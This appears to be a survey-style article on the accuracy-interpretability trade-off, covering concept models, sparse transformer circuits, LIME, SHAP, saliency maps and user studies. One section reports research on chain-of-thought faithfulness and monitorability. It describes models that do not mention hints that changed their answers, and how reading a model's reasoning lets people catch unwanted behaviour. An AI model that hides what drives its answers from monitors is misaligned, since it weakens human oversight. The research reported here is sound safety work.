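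Formally, concept $i$ leaks information about the answer when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat C_i$ is the model's score, $C_i$ is the true concept and $Y$ is the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns such comparisons into scores. Using one of them, Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage with yes/no concepts and more with graded ones. A simpler test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels now say nothing about the image, so a model that still predicts well must be smuggling information through.

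The low leakage of yes/no concepts on birds may be an artefact of how researchers label the data. Most follow Koh and colleagues in giving every bird of a species the same concepts. If most crows in the data have black wings, they label every crow as having black wings, even in a photograph that hides the wings. A model can therefore recognise the species by any means and infer the concepts from it. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with what annotators saw in each photograph only about 82% of the time. Most of the models that Alshami and colleagues tested had concept accuracies of 95% or 96%, which suggests that they had learned what is typical of the species instead of what is visible.

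Saralajew and colleagues then gave classifiers only the concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while concept models usually get more than 70%. A network could legitimately do better than 37.5%, since only one annotator labelled each photograph and the network may pick up real details that yes-or-no labels leave out. But when the researchers restricted each feature to a 33-by-33-pixel patch, the accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Even then, the model often used the head to score concepts about the wings or tail, because the head identifies the species.

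Leakage also undermines the claim that people can inspect and correct the concepts. In one popular design, blurring the body part that a concept names lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

### What preventing leakage costs

How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is prevented depends largely on whether its list of concepts is complete. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts gets only about 12% right, so no model limited to those concepts could do much better without leakage. Yes/no models also lose accuracy because they are harder to train. On the knee x-rays, where the list is nearly complete, even independent training didn't reduce accuracy.

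Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that models should be allowed to leak when the list is incomplete, provided that the extra information stays separate from the named concepts. The proposed training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

which is the average loss on the final answer after someone has set all the named concepts to their true values. This teaches the model to respond properly to corrections. With only 22 bird concepts, a model trained in this way, which also had 500 unnamed units, got 73.3% right, against 47.6% for an independent model without them. Its concept scores were almost as accurate, and for a typical species, about four of its five most heavily weighted units were the same as in the independent model.

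That is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a weaker defence of transparency, because nobody can interpret the unnamed units that account for most of the 26-point gain. If the model makes a mistake, the named concepts may have had nothing to do with it. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an equally partial one from a much less accurate model is no better.

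### How much understanding this buys

People seem to learn something from these explanations, but the evidence is thin. In a pilot study with 33 participants, Tomczyk and colleagues asked people to predict the network's decision from its explanation. People succeeded 51.5% of the time with the researchers' own design, which uses isolated parts, 46.5% with ProtoViT, and 38.4% with a saliency map, a heat map that another method draws after training. ProtoViT came second even though its explanations leave out most of what it uses. The only significant difference the researchers report is between their design and another part-based one, with which people succeeded 33.3% of the time.

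Both designs also explain only part of a decision. An isolated-parts model can show that a decision rested on an aircraft's tail and that the background played no part, and in tests so far it has been at most about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier. It can't show which features of the tail mattered, because a 40-layer transformer still processes each part. A concept model can name those features, but only if someone has listed the right concepts and checked that the scores track them. Researchers have tried hardest with birds, and the strictest concept model in the study by Saralajew and colleagues got less than half of the species right.

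## Do capable language models have to be opaque?

Nobody has yet built a language model that is capable by current standards and whose internal workings people can read. In the clearest experiment, OpenAI researchers removed most of the connections in small models, which made the models easier to trace but worse at predicting text. Having models write out their reasoning is a partial exception to the trade-off. It has made them more accurate and given people something to read, but the text leaves out some of what drives the answers.

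### Why a transformer is hard to read

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step passes every list through a large set of neurons. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

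Transformers are hard to read because each weight takes part in many unrelated behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for many concepts. Unlike the payroll program, a language model has no separate part that someone could read to learn why it closed a piece of quoted text with a double quotation mark.

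### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to force a transformer to keep its parts separate. They trained small models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each table, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. Training began with all the weights in use, and the share they kept shrank over roughly the first half. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

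To see whether this helped, the researchers looked for circuits. A circuit is a set of neurons and similar small units that carry out a particular task, together with the non-zero weights that connect them. The researchers wrote twenty tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string (quoted text in a program) with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

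They found the circuits by pruning. Every unit gets an on-off switch, and an optimiser sets the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of units left on and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one. A unit that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. Researchers call this mean ablation. The pruning looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

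The researchers then checked the circuits by switching off parts of the model. The model could still do the task when they switched off everything outside the circuit, but it did much worse when they switched off only the circuit.

The circuit for closing strings has twelve units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

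Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting failures before anyone has observed them is one of the main things people want from a transparent model.

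### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the average number of connections in a circuit, and capability by how well the model predicted ordinary code. They compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model, with nearly all its weights in use). The two predicted code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

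Among models with the same total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. The best available combinations form a frontier, along which improving one quality worsens the other. But larger models achieved better combinations across the whole frontier. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. The larger model has more possible positions for its connections and fewer connections per neuron.

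This result suggests that a bigger sparse model could make up for the capability lost to sparsity. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as a dense model of comparable capability. Modern chips multiply full blocks of numbers very quickly but handle scattered non-zero entries badly. An organisation with a fixed budget would therefore still have to give up a lot of capability to use a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues think that nobody will be able to train a frontier model in this way.

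The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even in the small models, it took a researcher about a day to understand one circuit, and they chose three that looked simple. They allow that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That would support the claim that capable language models have to be opaque, but their experiments don't show that this happens.

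### A readable circuit can be wrong about the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then asked whether the circuits described what the full models did.

One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model had to complete with "him" or "her". In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so the right answer could come from either of two rules, matching the first person's sex or choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% when both people were of the same sex, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different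 random settings, and it often produced a circuit that got almost all the same-sex sentences wrong, as the second rule would. A person could understand such a circuit perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Pruning also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit needed only about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task. This suggests pruning can build a circuit from parts that the full model doesn't use that way.

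Drori switched units off by setting them to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results may therefore be less damaging for OpenAI's circuits, and Drori attributes them to the pruning method, not sparse training. Still, nobody knows whether the 16-fold difference would hold up under a stricter test of faithfulness.

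### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked for descriptions that hold on all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

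To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}.$$

Here $CE_0$ is the prediction loss of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $CE_f$ the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery without explaining what the weight does.

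| Model | Rule passes on one new text, % of weights | Rule passes reliably on ten new texts, % of weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's story model, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design. Between those two, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule more than sixfold. Yet even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that these rules can't express, because the rules are mostly based on a word and its immediate neighbours. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a person may still not know what it does in those cases.

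### Frontier models

Sparse models are too expensive for most uses, so people who want to understand a frontier model have to study a dense one. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods explain the choice of a single token, but an answer may contain thousands. One method replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation, and training the replacement for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. They conclude that current methods are hard to scale to frontier models and leave many behaviours unexplained.

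Explanations of much simpler networks have also turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained how these networks found the answer, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found gaps in both.

Some results are more hopeful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits in dense models through individual neurons. Many researchers had assumed that they first needed a separate network to break the neurons' activity into simpler pieces, but the neurons gave an equally sparse description.

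Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The method worked less well on the only other task they tried. If it works on harder tasks, people might use a readable model to study an opaque one without giving up the opaque model's accuracy.

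### Reasoning in plain words

Many recent language models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This greatly improved their results in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and it gave people a text they could read without special tools. If that text showed what drove the answer, accuracy and transparency would clearly have risen together. However, the network that produces each word is as hard to interpret as before.

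Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open* gives the example "A Stanford Professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to (A), the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

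*Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to twelve models and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, but the models and hints differed, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The rate also depends on the scoring method. One model in *Lie to Me* scored 81.0% when another language model judged its reasoning and 71.9% under a second procedure.

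The final answer is much less informative than the reasoning. Among 10,506 answers that a hint had changed, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the following:

| Where the text mentions the hint | Share of answers, % |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Final answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

A user who saw only the final answers would learn of the hint in about a third of cases. But the researchers searched for keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

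### Which steps matter?

Hints are artificial, and a mention of the hint says little about the rest of the reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in ordinary solutions to mathematics problems. They stopped the model partway through a solution, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they added the next step and did the same again. The importance of step $a$ after text $s$ is

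$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the probability of reaching that answer before the step and $Q$ the probability after it.

In one geometry solution, two steps look almost the same. In the first, the model considers whether it set up the problem incorrectly, and the probability doesn't change. In the second, it considers whether it misplaced one point and finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

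Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps in a solution by reading its text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right ones. They did not test human readers, and the solutions came from fairly small models, with at most eight billion weights. But the results suggest that a person can follow every sentence of a chain of thought without knowing which sentences affected the answer.

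The researchers also compared one small model with and without its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning. With thinking on, the correct answer was already likely at the first step in 61% of solutions, up from 24%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. This seems too strong, because they estimated the probability at the first step by letting the model finish the solution, which involves further reasoning. A high probability shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, perhaps by reasoning each time.

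The difficulty of the problem also matters. On hard competition problems, nearly every solution had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, while fewer solutions to easier problems had such a step. Du and colleagues cite other work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on the complex problems where people consider opaque models unavoidable.

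### Useful without being complete

There is no single measure of faithfulness. Some tests edit the reasoning, and others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. Both then check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so training a model to do better on one doesn't guarantee an equal gain on the other. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that reasoning can also appear faithful while leaving out factors that the task depends on.

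An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, accepts that a model's written reasoning doesn't represent its full computation but argues that this rarely matters in practice. People need monitorability, meaning that a reader can tell from the written reasoning whether the model is doing something they want to catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most frontier reasoning models are "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning worked far better than looking only at actions and final answers.

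That is good evidence that written reasoning helps people supervise a model. A monitor that catches most bad behaviour is valuable even if it misses some. Explaining a single decision after something has gone wrong is harder, because the investigator needs to know whether the written reasoning for that decision left out the factor that determined it.

### Guessing the stars from the review

Some language tasks are simple enough for readable models to compete with opaque ones. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for predicting an Amazon customer's star rating from the text of the review. The study used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, split equally among the five star ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

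Twenty experts ranked each method for simplicity, transparency and explainability. The researchers combined these ranks with the number of parameters:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c=1}^{3} 0.2\,\frac{R_c}{R_{c,\max}} + 0.4\,\frac{P}{P_{\max}},$$

where $R_c$ is a method's average rank on criterion $c$ and $P$ its number of parameters. A higher score means a less interpretable method. Logistic regression scored 0.22, a small neural network 0.57, and BERT, a transformer with 184 million parameters, 1.00. BERT is so much larger than the rest that the second term is almost zero for every other method, and their scores depend almost entirely on the experts' opinions.

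| Method | Phones, % right | Office, % right | Automotive, % right | Video games, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (word list and rules) | 28.8 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| Logistic regression | 48.1 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| Small neural network | 48.8 | 54.6 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| BERT | 53.8 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression plus BERT's rating | 53.7 | 59.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |

The logistic regression and the small neural network used word counts that give less weight to common words. BERT beat logistic regression in every category, by 2.0 to 5.8 percentage points. It also had an advantage separate from its opacity, because its developers had already trained it on product reviews, whereas the logistic regression was trained only on the reviews in the study. The small neural network had no such earlier training, and on average it did about as well as logistic regression.

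There was also a large gap between two readable methods. Logistic regression beat VADER by about 22 points on average, probably because VADER's rules were written for social media and never adjusted to these reviews. Making a method more opaque sometimes made it less accurate. When the researchers replaced the word counts with Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers that people can't interpret, logistic regression's average accuracy fell from 50.5% to 44.7%.

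Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally rises as interpretability falls, with many exceptions. The most accurate method in the table is logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input. It averaged 55.4%, compared with 54.6% for BERT alone. A person can see how much weight the formula gives to each word and to BERT's rating, but not how BERT produced that rating.

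## Can an opaque model be explained afterwards, and are simple models better understood?

The trade-off would matter much less if people could keep an accurate opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards. Existing post-hoc methods can reveal serious faults in a model, but each only partly explains how the model works. Interpretable models also help less than one might expect. People find it easier to predict what a very small model will do, but seeing how a model works hasn't reliably helped them notice its mistakes.

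### How the main methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to what the opaque model does with similar inputs. Suppose a model decides that a message comes from an internet forum about atheism and not from one about Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, using only a few of the words and giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In general, it picks the simple model $g$ with the lowest value of

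$$D_x(f, g) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $D_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs near the case $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The reader sees the chosen words and their weights. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when one knows only the inputs in the set $S$. Input $i$ then gets the share

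$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs. In other words, one reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the average output changes when input $i$ appears, and averages that change over every possible order.

Here is an invented example with two inputs. A model gives credit applicants a risk score of 80 if they have both late payments and high debt, and 40 otherwise. Half of all applicants have late payments, a quarter have high debt, and the two are independent. For an applicant who has both:

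| What one knows about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 |
| Late payments | 50 |
| High debt | 60 |
| Both | 80 |

There are only two possible orders, so each change counts for half:

$$\phi_{\text{late}} = \tfrac12(50-45) + \tfrac12(80-60) = 12.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(60-45) + \tfrac12(80-50) = 22.5$$

The shares add up to 35, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing the output among the inputs that always adds up correctly, gives missing inputs no share, and never reduces an input's share when the model changes to rely on it more.

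The shares don't show how the inputs combine, though. A second model could start at 25 and add 25 for late payments and 30 for high debt. It would also have an average score of 45, give this applicant 80, and produce SHAP values of 12.5 and 22.5. Yet if the applicant paid off the debt, the score would fall to 40 under the first model and to 50 under the second. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes the general point that a single number per input can't show which people the input matters for, or which other inputs its effect depends on.

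SHAP values also take a lot of computation, because the formula covers every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. Programs therefore approximate the values, often by filling in the inputs missing from a subset as if all inputs were independent. Molnar, König and colleagues warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) that this creates unrealistic cases, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contained few or no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may mean very little.

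Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's classification. The original method, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), calculates how much the score for a class such as "husky" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and marks the pixels with the largest effect. These maps tend to be speckled. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses the coarser grids of numbers in a late layer of the network. It weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, adds the grids up, and keeps the positive parts as a heat map.

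*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be showing what the network learned. But according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depends on the pictures and the task, so a single test doesn't settle whether a method is good. Even a map that passes may explain little. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

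### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin's main objection applies to every post-hoc explanation method. If an explanation matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model, so any explanation that can't replace the model must misdescribe it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

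Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the model in full, and they aim only for faithfulness near the case being explained. When they tested LIME on small readable models, where they knew which words mattered, it found more than 90% of those words.

Still, "must be wrong" is too strong. SHAP values always add up to the model's actual output, yet they can't replace the model, because it has to be run to get them. The two credit models share an explanation that is correct for both but leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. The 90% figure is also less of a problem if people can run the explanation alongside the model and check whether they agree in the case at hand.

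Two models can produce the same output for different reasons, however. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending, which typically use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so a separate model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is black. That would be the wrong explanation of the original model's predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

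The errors of an explanation may also cluster. Suppose the disagreements in the 90% example all involve photographs taken at night, which make up a fifth of the data. The explanation is then wrong about half of the night photographs, and if their share rises to three-fifths, it is wrong 30% of the time. Li proves a general version of this. Let the explanation's error be within $\varepsilon$ of the true model's error overall, but at least $\delta$ higher on some type of case. If cases of that type replace a share $\lambda$ of the data, the explanation's error exceeds the true model's by at least

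$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon.$$

An explanation that people tested in one setting may therefore mislead them in another, even though the model hasn't changed.

People also misread explanations of a model as explanations of the world. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on twenty inputs of pure noise. SHAP showed that the model relied on those inputs, while scrambling them in the test data showed that none of them helped it predict. Both results were correct, because a model can rely on inputs that don't improve its predictions. Li fitted five accurate models to credit scores simulated from a known formula, and the average SHAP value for recent credit inquiries ranged from 35.6 to 41.8, against a true value of 37.5. Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation is valid, but each value may be right about its own model, and the differences are fairly small.

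### What a partial explanation is good for

An incomplete explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and are unrelated to religion. On new web pages, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the new pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but most online workers who saw explanations from both picked the better one.

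In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood on snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

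No group saw explanations of a good model, so general suspicion might have caused part of the fall in trust. But the second row shows that most of the students found the actual fault without a complete account of the network.

Another reply to Rudin is that people sensibly rely on many things they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and a radiologist may recognise a tumour without being able to say exactly how. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a full explanation before every use of a model. But doctors trusted aspirin because of its results, so the argument supports careful testing more than post-hoc explanation. Testing is also a reliable guide only as long as new cases resemble the tested ones.

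*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who call such explanations "fool's gold" and argue that even an exact copy of a model's reasoning wouldn't be enough to justify acting on its output. The second point is true, but it also applies to interpretable models. A judge could follow every line of a four-line rule list for predicting reoffending and still doubt that it gives a good reason to keep somebody in jail.

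### Do people understand interpretable models better?

The argument so far depends on people understanding an interpretable model when they look at it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two public datasets. The first has records of 1,044 Portuguese students and was used to predict who will fail the final year of high school, so that the school can offer them tutoring. The second covers 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and was used to predict whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, which helps tax assessors decide where to send inspectors.

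The researchers trained three opaque and four interpretable models on each dataset. They assumed that a school or tax office could act on only a quarter of the cases, so besides accuracy they measured precision, meaning the share of the top-scoring quarter that the model had flagged correctly. The best opaque model was about one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable one on both datasets. On houses, XGBoost also had a precision of 85%, seven points above any interpretable model. But the participants never saw XGBoost. They saw these three:

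| Model | Students: accuracy, % | Students: precision, % | Houses: accuracy, % | Houses: precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (opaque) | 87 | 70 | 89 | 78 |
| Linear regression | 87 | 70 | 87 | 74 |
| Decision tree | 82 | 58 | 86 | 78 |

Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools for the student data and 168 who worked in property for the housing data. Each person used one opaque and one interpretable system, in random order. Every system came with a description and a ranking of its inputs by overall importance. The tree also came with its diagram, the regression with its formula, and the forest with either SHAP values or nothing more. For each system, participants had to predict its output for one student or house and name its most important input overall. They then rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

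Neither group showed a significant difference between opaque and interpretable systems on either task, and both rated the interpretable systems as more confusing. People who saw the tree did worst at naming the most important input, because many picked the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, regardless of its rank. For houses, the answers of the 76 people who saw the tree split among three inputs, so at most 30 were right. Of the 88 who saw the forest with SHAP values, 75 chose the right input. The regression formula helped people name the most important input but not predict an output. For students, people predicted outputs best with the forest alone, which gave them the least to read.

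Bell and colleagues compare this to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it makes a picture. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limits of the study. A teacher who doesn't understand a system can still guess from a student's first-year grade that it will predict failure. Only the forest's screen marked the more important inputs with darker rows, so naming the most important one was partly a matter of reading colours. Each person also did each task only once per system, which makes modest differences easy to miss. The study shows convincingly that a readable form doesn't guarantee understanding, but it is weaker evidence that people understand opaque models just as well.

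A larger set of experiments did find an advantage for transparency, but only when the model was very small. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients. People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, and those who saw the eight-input model's coefficients were worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients.

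This fits Bell's finding that more information can confuse people, as does a result in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). Participants in that study understood a ranking of inputs better than a display of the model's own structure, even though the display contained complete information about the model.

### Does it matter to people whether an explanation is faithful?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the fidelity argument on 200 participants. They showed them a series of wavy lines and said that an AI had sorted the lines into two classes. In fact, the class depended only on a peak or dip that the researchers had hidden in each line. A heat map supposedly marked the part of the line that mattered. For some participants it covered exactly the right part, and for others the researchers had moved it partly off target. Participants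 couldn't rely on common sense, as a teacher could in Bell's study. After twenty practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the class of twenty more lines without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap of the heat map with the right stretch, % | Predictions correct, % | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
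| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Rudin is right, then, that an unfaithful explanation can be close to useless, at least when people have nothing else to go on. Whether a small loss of faithfulness matters is still open, because the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. (This is also a different measure from Rudin's 90%, which counts how often two models give the same output.)

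Even a perfect heat map didn't help most people much. Only 23 of the 51 who had one got at least 80% of their predictions right, and 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% overlap, when their predictions were little better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

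In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than those who saw no formula, although it could have alerted them to the problem. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants and lower prices.

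The likely reason is that the formula took attention away from the apartment. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. People who saw a formula also corrected mistakes better when they had written down their own estimate before seeing the model's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that measures that make people think first reduce blind acceptance of AI advice but often make a system less pleasant and harder to use.

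Recent studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases, and those who started with a wrong answer kept it about half the time when the AI was right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that explanations of cause and effect help people recognise when an AI is unreliable, but also that a wrong text and a wrong picture together doubly mislead people. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the results of user studies are inconsistent, and that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, including wrong ones. This is a concern for interpretable models, many of which consist of rules or comparisons with past examples.

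These results conflict less with the wolf and husky experiment than they seem to. Ribeiro's students knew something about machine learning, were judging a whole model, and could compare several explanations until they saw a pattern. The people pricing apartments had to notice one bad output in a series without warning. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who test a model before release than to those who use it case by case.

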